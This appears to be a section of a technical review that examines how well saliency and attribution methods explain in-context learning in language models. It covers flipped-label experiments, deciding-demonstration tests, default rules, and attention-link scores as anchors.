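Kossen and colleagues ran several tests of this kind on Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models, using nine classification tasks and as many demonstrations as fit in the prompt. When they randomized the labels, Llama-2-70B's average log-probability for the correct label fell on all nine tasks. It fell by 0.51 on film reviews and by 0.80 on news topics, equivalent to multiplying the probability by 0.6 and 0.45 respectively.

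In another task, designed to rule out prior knowledge, the models had to identify who wrote each of a set of private messages between two of the paper's authors. No training data could have included these messages, so a model that beats chance has to be learning from the labelled demonstrations. Every model beat chance except the instruction-tuned Falcon-7B. This is very clean evidence that those models use the labels, and it doesn't rely on a saliency map.

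Their other tests show that using the labels is a matter of degree. When they replaced "negative" and "positive" with "A" and "B", the models learned either assignment about equally well, more slowly than ordinary labels but faster than flipped ones. The models learned to give the flipped answers more often than chance, but they remained less certain than with ordinary labels. On film reviews, the entropy of Llama-2-7B's predictions was 0.52 higher with flipped labels than with ordinary ones, where complete uncertainty between two labels is 0.69. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the difference was 0.17. These gaps leveled off as the number of demonstrations grew, so more demonstrations would probably not have closed them.

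The order of the demonstrations also matters. Kossen and colleagues gave models a run of correctly labelled demonstrations followed by an equal number with flipped labels, then reversed the order. The predictions leaned toward whichever labels came later. A low score on an early label could therefore accurately reflect that it had less influence than a later one, but this doesn't mean it had none.

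#### Can small models follow flipped labels?

Krishna Kumar argues that models of 1 to 12 billion parameters can't override the usual meanings of labels. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero for all eight models on all eight tasks. But the rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. These two labels always differ, so no answer can match both, and the rate would be zero even for a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly.

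The accuracy figures from the same experiments are more informative. These are for film-review sentences, with accuracy measured against the true labels:

| Model | 1 flipped | 2 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped | 8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% | 91.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 86.6% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 78.3% | 64.7% | 52.1% | 94.0% |
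| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% | 90.7% |

Every demonstration in the flipped prompts had a flipped label, so the columns differ in the amount of contradictory evidence. Qwen2.5-7B was 92.3% accurate with one flipped demonstration and 93.7% accurate with one correct one. With eight flipped demonstrations, its accuracy was 42 points lower than with eight correct ones, so testing only one demonstration could easily suggest, wrongly, that the model ignores labels. The instruction-tuned Llama model gave the flipped answer 52.6% of the time with eight, so it neither ignored the labels nor consistently followed them. Gemma-3-4B changed much less. On a task about whether two questions are paraphrases, flipping eight labels lowered the instruction-tuned Llama model's accuracy by only about 7 points. How much a model uses labels evidently depends on the task as well as the model.

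Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, reach a different conclusion about small models. They tested seven models of about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, including some that replace attention wholly or partly with another mechanism. On 16 tasks, they consistently swapped the correct answer for a wrong one and counted the swapped answer as correct. All seven models improved when they saw demonstrations of the new rule, so they hadn't ignored the labels. They may not have mostly followed the new rule, though, because the improvement is relative to having no demonstrations, where the usual meanings of the labels work against the swapped answers.

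#### Correct demonstrations that do harm

In their experiment with reversed but correctly labelled film reviews, Qiu and colleagues also varied how many of the 32 demonstrations they changed, and averaged over 100 random selections. Their intermediate results look a lot like the example with two interchangeable demonstrations:

| Demonstrations changed, of 32 | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
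| 0 | 96.4% | 98.2% |
| 16 | 94.7% | 96.9% |
| 24 | 88.2% | 94.9% |
| 28 | 72.9% | 88.6% |
| 32 | 56.9% | 66.0% |

Changing a random half of the demonstrations lowered Llama-2-7B's score by less than 2 points. If the effects of the two halves simply added up, changing all 32 would have lowered it by about 3 or 4 points, but it fell by nearly 40. Even a few original demonstrations seem to have been enough to prevent most of the drop. The comparison isn't exact, because the changed demonstrations could mislead the model as well as deprive it of information. It is still a good reason not to conclude that the model ignores demonstrations just because changing one, or even sixteen, has little effect.

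Accuracy also depended on which demonstrations were left unchanged. With 28 changed, Llama-2-7B was 58.1% accurate when the four originals came first, farthest from the query, and 70.1% accurate when they came last. Llama-3.1-8B was instead more accurate when the originals came first (92.8%) than when they came last (85.2%).

Qiu and colleagues found smaller effects on logic puzzles when they added distracting facts to eight demonstrations and shuffled the premises, but left the reasoning and answers unchanged. On the hard puzzles, accuracy fell from 57.8% to 51.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 87.1% to 86.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. The larger model's small drop could mean that it ignored the distractions, or that it processed them but discounted them. Accuracy can't distinguish these two cases, but a saliency map might help by showing whether the output remained sensitive to the distracting text.

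#### Images and their answers

The visual demonstrations in Shabtay and colleagues' study provide a test of a claim about neglect. They argue that models underuse the images in demonstrations, and they fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 23,578 puzzles in which only the pairing of images and answers reveals the rule. They then corrupted the demonstrations on five other tasks in several ways. With four demonstrations per query, the resulting accuracies were as follows:

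| Demonstrations | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66.6% | 88.6% |
| Answers shuffled | 35.7% | 36.3% |
| Images shuffled | 36.1% | 36.6% |
| Taken from a different rule | 16.4% | 10.0% |
| None | 32.4% | 25.7% |

When the images were shuffled, the original model lost about 31 points and the fine-tuned one lost about 52. The original model therefore depended less on the pairing, but it clearly still used the images. Shuffling them leaves the prompt's text unchanged, so a model that used only the text would have given the same answers. With two demonstrations, the loss was smaller but still about 20 points.

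Both models had nearly the same accuracy once the pairs were broken. The fine-tuned model's accuracy dropped more almost entirely because it started higher, which means that the model gained more from intact pairs. Both models did worse with demonstrations of a different rule than with no demonstrations, so the original model probably used what the demonstrations showed. Its attention weights alone would have suggested that it used them less, since only a small share of its attention to the demonstrations went to the images.

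### What has to accompany the map

Before claiming that a model ignored a changed part, a researcher should make the change and report its effect on the logit gap, not just on the answer. The average effect is not enough, because a label change that raises the gap on some queries and lowers it on others may have an average effect of zero. If the gap moves appreciably, the model did not ignore the change, even if the saliency score is low.

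If the gap hardly moves, the researcher should next check for overlap by changing all the demonstrations that could teach the same rule, both separately and together. Four demonstrations have only 16 possible combinations of changed and unchanged, so the researcher can run them all. With 32 there are more than four billion, so random selections like those of Qiu and colleagues are more practical. Single changes are still necessary because two demonstrations with opposite effects may cancel out when both change.

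The model's prior knowledge needs a separate test. Labels such as "A" and "B", or a task as unfamiliar as the private messages, prevent the model from relying on what "positive" normally means. These tests also serve as a positive control. If the same procedure detects an effect of the labels there but not on film reviews, it is more plausible that the model ignores the labels on film reviews. If it detects no effect in either case, the procedure may be too weak. An unfamiliar task can still be an unfair test, because a model may fall back on a default rule when the demonstrations fit more than one rule.

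Even then, the conclusion should specify the model, the edit, the queries, and how large an effect the test could have missed. If changing all the relevant labels alters the answer on none of 60 independently chosen queries, the true rate of altered answers could still be almost 5%, at 95% confidence. With only 20 queries, the number used for the GPT-2 saliency results, it could be as high as 14%.

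## Can saliency find the demonstration that decided the answer?

Ye and colleagues (Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, July 2025) used artificial tasks that, unlike the film prompt, contain a demonstration known in advance to settle which of two rules applies. They counted how often each scoring method ranked that demonstration highest.

### One demonstration that settles the rule

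Their add-or-multiply task looks like this, except that the real prompts have at least ten demonstrations:

```
aa → aaaa
hh → hhhh
vvv → vvvvv
i →
```

In the first two lines, two letters become four, which could mean adding two letters or doubling the number of letters. In the third line, three letters become five, so the rule is adding two and the right answer for "i" is "iii". If the third line had ended in six letters, the rule would be doubling and the right answer would be "ii".

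In general, adding $m$ letters to an input of $k$ letters has the same result as multiplying its length by $n$ only if

$$k + m = nk, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{m}{n-1}$$

With $m = n = 2$, every ambiguous demonstration must have two letters, and the deciding demonstration must have a different number of letters. Ninety-nine ambiguous demonstrations would provide no more evidence about which rule applies than one would.

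Four other tasks have the same structure. The sixth, associative recall, has no competing rules, and the model only has to look up a key that already appeared in the prompt. Where the table gives two outputs, they are listed in the same order as the rules that produce them.

| Task | Competing rules | Ambiguous demonstrations | Deciding demonstration | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-or-distinct | Copy the third letter, or copy the odd one out | aaba → b | kikk → k or i | ooop → o or p |
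| Add-or-multiply | Add two letters, or double the length | aa → aaaa | vvv → vvvvv or vvvvvv | i → iii or ii |
| Verb-object | True if the verb is "like", or if the object is a city | like [city] → True; love [animal] → False | like [animal] → True or False | love [city] → False or True |
| Tense-article | True if the verb ends in "-ing", or if the first word is "The" | The [noun] [verb]-ing → True; A [noun] [past verb] → False | A [noun] [verb]-ing → True or False | The [noun] [past verb] → False or True |
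| Pos-title | True if there is an adjective, or if the sentence is in title case | Title case with adjective → True; lower case without → False | Lower case with adjective → True or False | Title case without adjective → False or True |
| Associative recall | None | a → 6; w → 5 | g → 3 | g → 3 |

The design borrows from research on language learning, where psychologists and linguists give learners evidence that fits several rules and see which they adopt. Ye and colleagues added the deciding demonstration to test the attribution methods rather than the learner's preferences.

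The experiments used Llama 2 (7B and 13B), Gemma 2 (2B, 9B and 27B) and Mistral-7B. Each task had 360 questions, split evenly between the two rules, and each prompt had 10, 50 or 100 demonstrations. The deciding demonstration could appear in any position except the first.

The test only makes sense if the model can do the task, so Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each task, using words and letters that did not appear in the test. The only exception was Gemma-2-27B on associative recall, which the original model already did well enough. The fine-tuned models answered nearly all questions correctly in most tasks when given demonstrations, but did no better than chance without them, so they had not learned to answer from the query alone. Ye and colleagues then scored only the questions that a model got right.

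Fine-tuning makes the test cleaner but less like ordinary in-context learning, because a fine-tuned model has already been trained on the task and mainly has to identify which rule applies in a given prompt. Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in the original models, although attribution was less accurate for them on the tasks with sentences.

### How the methods did

Ye and colleagues report top-1 accuracy, the share of questions in which the deciding demonstration gets the highest score, and top-2 accuracy, which also counts second place. With ten demonstrations, guessing would give 10% and 20%. They justify top-2 accuracy by pointing out that a model has to compare the deciding demonstration with at least one other to identify the rule. For example, "Like [animal] → True" doesn't reveal the rule by itself, since either word could be the reason for "True".

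Ye and colleagues compared erasure, gradient norm, gradient times input and integrated gradients. They also tried three simpler approaches: picking the demonstration whose text was closest to the query and its answer, using attention weights, and telling the model the correct answer and asking it to name the most helpful demonstration.

Erasure generally did best. The researchers regard this mostly as a check on their design, because the tasks are supposed to be unsolvable without the deciding demonstration. Erasure also had the advantage of capturing interactions between an input and its output, because they erased each demonstration whole but summed separate token scores for the gradient methods. However, erasure takes a lot of computation, with 100 extra runs for a prompt with 100 demonstrations.

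The plain gradient norm was usually the most accurate gradient method, especially by top-2 accuracy. Researchers developed gradient times input and integrated gradients partly to correct its faults, but neither had a substantial advantage over it, and integrated gradients was the least accurate gradient method on all six tasks. Attention weights generally did poorly. Comparing texts did fairly well but was often worse than the gradient norm.

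Associative recall is the easiest of these tests to interpret. The relevant demonstration is the query followed by its answer, so text comparison should find it easily, and the model can't guess the answer from general knowledge. Some attribution methods still failed frequently on this task, which is hard to explain by a flaw in the task.

Verb-object, tense-article and pos-title were difficult for practically every method, and their templates suggest a reason. In add-or-multiply, the deciding demonstration has an input of a visibly different length. In the three harder tasks, every part of the deciding demonstration also occurs elsewhere in the prompt, and only the combination is new. For example, "like", animals and "True" all appear in ambiguous demonstrations. Scoring tokens separately and then adding up the scores may be a poor way to find a combination. Also, the right answer to the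 query is always the opposite of the deciding demonstration's label, so the model can't copy that label. Ye and colleagues did not test whether either feature caused the difficulty.

#### Checks on the scoring

In the add-or-multiply prompt above, the deciding demonstration has eight letters and the others have six, so it would rank first by summed score even if every letter scored the same. But length is unlikely to explain most of the results, because they were similar when the maximum token score was used instead of the sum.

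Integrated gradients was the only one of the four methods run without a foil, so the comparison is slightly uneven. However, the other three performed very similarly with or without a foil, so its absence probably isn't why integrated gradients did badly.

The deciding demonstration's position in the prompt also affected accuracy, but in no consistent way. In Gemma-2-2B, erasure and gradient norm were more accurate on verb-object when that demonstration came early, and integrated gradients was more accurate on associative recall when it came late. An average over all positions can therefore hide the fact that a method works well in one part of the prompt and badly in another.

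Ye and colleagues also ran a version in which the model reasoned in writing before it answered, and the results were poor. As in Wu and colleagues' experiments, the answer may then depend mostly on what the model has just written.

### Larger models and longer prompts

Gradient methods tended to be less accurate in larger models. Asking the model directly worked better as models grew, especially on the linear-or-distinct and associative recall tasks. A method that works on a 2-billion-parameter model may therefore need retesting on a 27-billion-parameter one.

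The reason the gradient methods got worse is less clear. Larger models may be more nonlinear, so a gradient at one point describes them less well. They may also depend on the deciding demonstration less often, in which case a low score for it would be correct. The comparison covers only two sizes of Llama 2 and three of Gemma 2, all released in 2023 or 2024.

The success of direct questioning also needs some caution, because the model is given the prompt and the right answer and asked which demonstration was most helpful. A capable model can work this out from the text, as a person could, without reporting anything about how it reached its own answer. Picking the right demonstration shows that the explanation is plausible, but doesn't establish whether it is faithful.

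Adding demonstrations did not generally make the gradient norm less accurate. Ye and colleagues calculated the correlation between its accuracy and the number of demonstrations for four models on six tasks. The correlation was positive in 16 of the 24 cases, where accuracy changed by up to 49 percentage points. In the eight negative cases, accuracy changed by 7 points or less. Each correlation rests on only three prompt lengths, so the size of the changes is more informative than the correlations.

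The chance of guessing right falls from 10% with ten demonstrations to 1% with a hundred, so keeping the same accuracy in a longer prompt is an improvement relative to chance. Results for gradient times input were more mixed. On pos-title in Gemma-2-2B, its accuracy changed by 28 points, and the correlation was strongly negative. Direct questioning got worse with more demonstrations in all 24 cases, by 90 points in one of them.

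The added text in these prompts is all short demonstrations of the same task, so the results don't show how the scores would behave in a long prompt full of irrelevant text.

### Why erasure missed the deciding demonstration

If the tasks were impossible without the deciding demonstration, erasure should have found it almost every time. To see why it didn't, Ye and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B without that demonstration. With only ambiguous demonstrations left, the model almost always copied the third letter on linear-or-distinct. It was right 98.0% of the time when that was the rule, and 0.5% of the time when the rule was to copy the odd one out.

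The other tasks had default rules too, although some were weaker:

| Task | Accuracy without the deciding demonstration, favored rule correct | Same, other rule correct | Erasure, top-1 | Erasure, top-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-or-distinct | 98.0% | 0.5% | 56.0% | 58.2% |
| Add-or-multiply | 65.5% | 34.5% | 92.2% | 93.1% |
| Verb-object | 100.0% | 0.0% | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| Tense-article | 98.0% | 2.0% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
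| Pos-title | 68.5% | 31.5% | 51.1% | 59.0% |

A short calculation shows how a default rule defeats erasure. Let $q$ be the probability of the right answer with the full prompt and $q_0$ its probability after the researcher removes the deciding demonstration. If only two answers are possible, the contrastive erasure score is

$$(q - q_0) - \big[(1-q) - (1-q_0)\big] = 2(q - q_0)$$

Suppose $q = 0.99$. If the default rule is wrong for this question, $q_0$ might be 0.02, and the score is 1.94. If the default rule is right, $q_0$ might be 0.98, and the score is only 0.02. Removing one of the ambiguous demonstrations could easily have an effect as large as 0.02 by chance.

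Since each rule is correct in half of the questions, a model with a strong default needs the deciding demonstration in only half of them. Suppose that erasure finds it every time in that half and does no better than guessing in the other half. With ten demonstrations, we would expect

$$\text{top-1} = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 55\%, \qquad \text{top-2} = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 60\%$$

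The figures for linear-or-distinct, verb-object and tense-article are all within about 8 points of these, so the default rule accounts for most of what erasure missed there.

It does not explain the difference between add-or-multiply and pos-title. Their accuracies without the deciding demonstration are almost the same, yet erasure found it 92.2% of the time in one task and 51.1% in the other. One possibility is that the model was undecided on each add-or-multiply question, with a probability of perhaps 0.6 for one answer. Removing the deciding demonstration would noticeably lower the probability of the right answer, even if that answer remained the most likely. On pos-title, the model may have been confident each time but favored different rules in different prompts. We could distinguish these cases from the model's probabilities, but not from accuracy alone.

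#### Is a miss always a mistake?

A model could answer every linear-or-distinct question correctly with the policy "copy the third letter unless a demonstration contradicts this". When the third letter is correct, no demonstration contradicts the policy, so the model would give the same answer without the deciding demonstration, even though that demonstration is logically necessary to identify the rule.

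For a model with this policy, the demonstration that counts as correct is one the model could have done without in half of the questions. A faithful map of the effect of removal need not give that demonstration a high score in those questions, so 100% accuracy is the wrong target for any method meant to measure that effect.

The answer may still depend on what the deciding demonstration contains, even when it doesn't depend on whether the demonstration is there. Changing that demonstration's output from the third letter to the odd one out would presumably make the model switch rules. Changing an ambiguous demonstration's output couldn't do this, because both rules give the same output and any other output would fit neither. Swapping the output can detect this dependence, but erasing the demonstration can't. A gradient might also detect it, although changing a whole letter is a much larger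 step than a gradient describes.

Another practical problem with picking the highest-scoring demonstration is that one always ranks first, even if none of them affected the answer. The model may have fallen back on a default rule, which comes from its weights and so can't be attributed to any token in the prompt. A researcher who reports only the top demonstration would miss this. The size of the scores gives some warning, at least for erasure, where a top score of 0.02 is clearly different from one of 1.94.

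Other tests have also found a gap between what researchers expect an explanation to show and what the model relied on. *ICE* (2026), a framework for evaluating explanations by intervention, found almost no correlation ($|r| < 0.04$) in three models between how faithful explanations were and how well they matched the reasons people had marked. The deciding demonstration is a more rigorous choice than an annotator's opinion, but it is still the researchers' view of what the model should have used.

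### Default rules on ordinary text

Default rules also appear outside these odd tasks and without fine-tuning on them. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) found strong defaults in GPT-3 models without fine-tuning them on the test tasks. They gave the models 16 demonstrations in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one prompt, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review, and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review. The models then had to label texts such as positive restaurant reviews, where sentiment and topic pointed to different labels.

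Davinci and text-davinci-002 both generally relied on sentiment rather than topic, length or individual words. On tasks with pairs of sentences, davinci tended to use superficial features such as shared words, while text-davinci-002, which had extra training on instructions, favored the meaning that the dataset's labels describe. On comments labelled for toxicity, neither model had a clear preference.

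Si and colleagues also included demonstrations that settled which feature to use, much like those of Ye and colleagues. When they tried to steer text-davinci-002 toward the less usual features, it followed them in 30.5% of test cases with ambiguous demonstrations. Demonstrations that ruled out the alternative raised this to only 51.6%. Replacing the labels 0 and 1 with descriptive words, such as "short" and "long", worked slightly better, at 54.9%. Adding an explanation to each demonstration worked best, at 64.3%.

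The film prompt may therefore have no deciding demonstration. Its labels, "positive" and "negative", already name the feature, and these models tended to use sentiment anyway. A saliency map that gives all four reviews similar, low scores may well be correct.

Demonstrations can also establish a rule together. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) studied film-review sentences and a six-class question-sorting task, and concluded that the model derives the rule from relations across the demonstrations. The rule's direct contribution was concentrated at the label tokens. Weakening it there lowered the answer's margin almost as much as weakening it at every demonstration token, while weakening it at the input tokens had much less effect. When the evidence is spread over several labels, there may be no single demonstration that decided the answer.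 Adding up the saliency scores within each demonstration could also obscure the labels' scores by combining them with those of the review words.

### Why the simplest gradient did better

Default rules limit every method that measures the effect of removal, but they don't explain why the gradient norm beat more elaborate gradient scores on the same questions. Ye and colleagues offer a separate explanation for why each of those scores did worse.

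Gradient times input depends on the size of a token's embedding as well as on the gradient. That size mostly reflects general properties of the word, such as how common it is. In a prompt made of letters, numbers and random words, a token's frequency is unrelated to whether it reveals the rule, so multiplying by the embedding may only add noise. This might be different in ordinary text, where rare words are often informative.

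A more serious problem with integrated gradients is that the points along its straight path do not represent real text. Sanyal and Ren (2021) got better results on several sentiment datasets by using paths that stay close to the embeddings of actual words (*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*).

Ye and colleagues extend this worry to whole prompts. One can imagine the path from nothing to "excellent" passing through "okay", "decent" and "good", which all concern the same question, but a whole prompt has no such intermediate versions. When every embedding in the add-or-multiply prompt is at half strength, it is unclear whether the model is still adding letters, multiplying them or doing neither. The deciding demonstration's score then includes gradients from points where the model may have been doing a different task. This explanation is reasonable, but they did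 not test it, for example by checking which rule the model followed along the path.

Ye and colleagues compared two baselines for integrated gradients in Gemma-2-2B. An all-zero baseline gave consistently better results than one made of padding tokens, which software uses to fill empty space in a prompt, so the method's poor performance doesn't come from choosing the worse of the two. Another baseline or path might still do better. More steps might also help, since they used the software's default settings.

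### Do Datta and colleagues contradict this?

In a 2025 ICLR workshop paper, Datta and colleagues found that integrated gradients reliably measure the influence of individual demonstrations. On its face, this is hard to reconcile with integrated gradients ranking last among the gradient methods on six tasks.

However, the two claims use different measures of success. One concerns influence, meaning how much each demonstration affected the output. Ye and colleagues instead asked whether the map ranked one demonstration, which they had chosen in advance for logical reasons, first or second. Suppose a default rule already gives the right answer, and removing the deciding demonstration would lower that answer's probability by 0.01, while removing the last demonstration would lower it by 0.03. A map that scored them 0.01 and 0.03 would describe their influence perfectly, but Ye and colleagues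 would record a top-1 miss because the deciding demonstration did not rank first.

The default rules can't account for the whole difference, because they also handicap erasure, which still came out ahead. Associative recall has no default rule, since the model needs the right pair, and integrated gradients was the least accurate gradient method there too. If integrated gradients were faithful in general, it should have done better on that task. It is safer to conclude that it can be faithful in some settings and not in others. *ICE* cites earlier work by Madsen and colleagues, which found more broadly that the faithfulness of explanations varied with the type of explanation, the model and the task.

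Prompt format may be one of the settings that matter. Datta and colleagues say their results indicate which formats suit integrated gradients best. Ye and colleagues used prompts made of terse strings of letters or template sentences, which may not be among those formats. A researcher could test this by putting the same associative-recall pairs into several formats and checking whether the accuracy of integrated gradients changes.

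#### Do later demonstrations really matter more?

Datta and colleagues found higher scores for later demonstrations, which agrees with results from methods that don't use gradients. These scores could reflect a real preference in the model. Kossen and colleagues found such a preference by reordering the demonstrations, without using saliency.

The attribution method could also produce the pattern. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) argue that attribution methods are biased toward certain words and positions, which helps explain why different methods can give very different explanations of the same input. If integrated gradients tends to give higher scores to the end of a text, its scores would rise toward the query even in a model that treated all positions alike. *Jacobian Scopes* reported the opposite tendency, so the direction of any bias may depend on the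 model and the text.

Agreement with other methods about the average effect of position is weak evidence that individual saliency maps are accurate. A method that always ranked the last demonstration first, regardless of the prompt's content, would agree on average that later demonstrations matter more. But the tasks of Ye and colleagues have ten demonstrations, and the deciding one is equally likely to be in any of nine positions. This method would identify it in 11% of questions, which is about the same as guessing.

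Shuffling the demonstrations separates the two explanations better. If the deciding demonstration keeps a high score in every position, the method is responding to its content. If the last position scores high whichever demonstration fills it, a researcher still has to find out whether the model or the method is responsible. It would help to remove each demonstration in turn and compare the measured effect with its score on each prompt. This would also make the claims of Ye and Datta and their colleagues comparable, provided that prompts where a default rule gives the right answer are counted separately.

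## What do saliency scores on attention links add?

A saliency map of input tokens may show that the answer to the film prompt is sensitive to "wonderful", but not how that word affects the answer. The last position, where the answer appears, may attend to "wonderful" directly. Or information about the word may first move to the label "positive" after the review, and the last position may then attend to the label. The gradient at the word's embedding sums the effects of both routes.

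Researchers can also compute saliency for the attention links between positions. In each layer, every link from a position to an earlier one it attends to gets its own score. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used these scores in *Label Words are Anchors* to trace how information from demonstrations reaches the answer.

### Scoring a link

Let $A_{h,l}(i,j)$ be the attention weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to position $j$ when it updates position $i$, and let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss. The saliency of the link from $j$ to $i$ is

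$$I_l(i,j) = \left| \sum_h A_{h,l}(i,j)\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,l}(i,j)} \right|$$

The saliency score for an attention link is gradient times input, with the attention weight in place of an embedding. Each product estimates how much the loss would fall if that weight were zero.

A small example shows why link scores can distinguish routes. Suppose that a review carries a signal $r = 1$. The label attends to the review with weight $\alpha$, the answer position attends to the label with weight $\beta$, and the answer position also attends to the review directly with weight $\gamma$. The output is then

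$$f = \gamma r + \alpha\beta r$$

| Weights | Gradient with respect to $r$ | Review to answer | Review to label | Label to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last three columns give the link scores, computed with $f$ as the output instead of the loss. The input gradient is the same in both rows, but the link scores show that the signal goes directly to the answer in the first row and through the label in the second. The attention weight $\alpha$ would not show this difference, since it is 1 in both rows.

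The formula adds up the heads' scores before taking the absolute value, so one head's 0.3 and another's −0.3 cancel. Taking absolute values first would give 0.6. Wang and colleagues got similar results both ways. *METER* (2026), a test of causal reasoning, takes absolute values first.

### What the gradient adds to an attention weight

The dispute over attention as explanation is partly about what counts as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) recounts that Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace that attention may provide one explanation even if other attention weights would give the same prediction. For a saliency map, it matters more whether a high attention weight predicts a large effect.

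Serrano and Smith compared ways of ranking the items in a classifier's final attention layer by removing them in order of supposed importance until the classification changed. They tried 16 networks in which an encoder first mixed information from neighboring words or sentences. In every network, ranking by the gradient with respect to the attention weights needed fewer removals than ranking by the weights at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the weight often did slightly better than the gradient alone. A 2026 survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, likewise concludes that methods combining gradients with attention generally outperform attention alone.

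The chain rule explains why the gradient helps. A head adds $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ to position $i$, where $v_j$ is the vector it takes from position $j$. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to this sum, then

$$A_{ij}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{ij}} = A_{ij}\,(g_i \cdot v_j)$$

The score therefore depends on both the vector and its weight. If the first token of the prompt has a weight of 0.7 but $g_i \cdot v_j$ is 0.01, its link scores 0.007, while a label with a weight of 0.1 and a dot product of 2 scores 0.2.

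Multiplying by the gradient doesn't solve other problems. The score is still a first-order estimate, and because it uses the loss, it shrinks as the model becomes more confident. It also treats each attention weight as if it could change alone, although a head's weights must add up to one. If every position held the same vector, redistributing the attention would have no effect, yet every link could have a high score.

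The gradient also doesn't show what information passes along a link. After several layers, the vector at "positive" contains information from both the label and earlier text. Serrano and Smith found signs of this mixing in their networks. It usually took many more removals to change a classification when a recurrent encoder had spread information across the whole text than when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention weights ranked the items about as well as gradients did, or better.

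### Labels as anchors

Wang and colleagues divided the links in each layer into three groups and averaged the scores in each. With $C$ labels at positions $p_1, \dots, p_C$ and the answer position at $q$, the first two averages are

$$S_{wp} = \frac{\sum_{k}\sum_{j<p_k} I_l(p_k, j)}{\sum_k |\{j : j < p_k\}|}, \qquad S_{pq} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C} I_l(q, p_k)$$

$S_{wp}$ covers links from text to labels, including the format words and any earlier demonstrations. $S_{pq}$ covers links from labels to the answer position. The third average, $S_{ww}$, covers all other links and is the benchmark.

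They computed these averages for GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, on four datasets: film reviews, questions sorted into six types, news sorted into four topics, and dialogues sorted into four emotions. Each prompt had one demonstration per label, and they used 1,000 test cases per dataset and five random seeds. On all four datasets, text-to-label links scored high in early layers, and label-to-answer links dominated in later ones. They concluded that labels act as "anchors", which gather information from the demonstrations in early layers and supply it to the answer position in later ones.

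However, a transformer's structure would produce some of this shift whatever the model had learned. In the last layer, only the vector at the answer position affects the prediction, so every link into a label has a gradient of exactly zero. These zeros also make $S_{ww}$ a flawed benchmark. In a prompt of 40 tokens with labels at positions 10 and 20, all 39 links into the answer position might score the same in the last layer. $S_{pq}$ would then equal that score, but $S_{ww}$ would average 37 such links with 713 zeros, making it about 20 times smaller. The labels would seem to dominate although they matter no more than any other token. Comparing $S_{pq}$ with the average of the other links into the answer position would be fairer.

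#### Blocking the links

In the next experiment, Wang and colleagues zeroed the attention weights from each label to all earlier positions in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, five layers at a time. They checked how often the predicted label stayed the same and how much the five most probable next words overlapped with the original five. Isolating the labels in the first five layers had a marked effect on both measures. Isolating them in the last five layers, or isolating random other words, had little effect.

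The last five layers are a weak comparison, because information that reaches a label that late has little or no chance to affect the answer. The random words are a better comparison. Removing weights can shrink a layer's output unnaturally. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights after each removal to prevent this, but Wang and colleagues don't mention doing so. The random words received the same treatment as the labels, though, so shrinkage alone probably doesn't explain why isolating labels did more damage.

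It is less clear what information the isolated labels lost. For one news article, the most probable next words were originally "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human". After early isolation, they were a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A". "World" was still the most probable of the four labels, so the predicted label did not change. In this case, the isolated labels seem to have lost information about the kind of answer required, rather than about which topic fitted the article.

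#### From label to answer

For the later layers, Wang and colleagues returned to raw attention weights. In each layer, they summed the attention weights from the answer position to each label across all heads, and tested how well these sums predicted the model's own answer. They measured this with AUC-ROC, the probability that a label gets more attention in a randomly chosen prompt where the model predicts it than in one where it does not. The late layers averaged close to 0.8 in both models, compared with 0.5 for chance.

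AUC-ROC depends only on the order of the values, so it doesn't matter if one label's vector is always longer than another's. But the result is only a correlation. For example, the word "superb" in the query could draw attention to the label "positive" and separately make that answer more probable.

Changing these attention links changes the model's answers. Training a multiplier for each label's attention weight in each head of GPT2-XL, using four extra examples per label, raised average accuracy from 51.9% to 68.6% and accuracy on film reviews from 61.3% to 90.1%. Adding the extra examples to the prompt as ordinary demonstrations instead gave an average of 46.9%. However, the model may use the links differently with the trained multipliers than it did without them.

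They also replaced the demonstrations with stored vectors from the label and format positions. GPT-J then gave the same label as with the full prompt 89.1% of the time. When random other words took the labels' place, it did so 49.0% of the time, or 71.1% for the best of 20 random sets. Keeping only the text of the labels and format words gave 53.5%, so the vectors at the labels must contain more than the labels themselves. Without the format vectors, the model favored common words like "the", so a map that highlights only the labels would miss format words that the model also needs.

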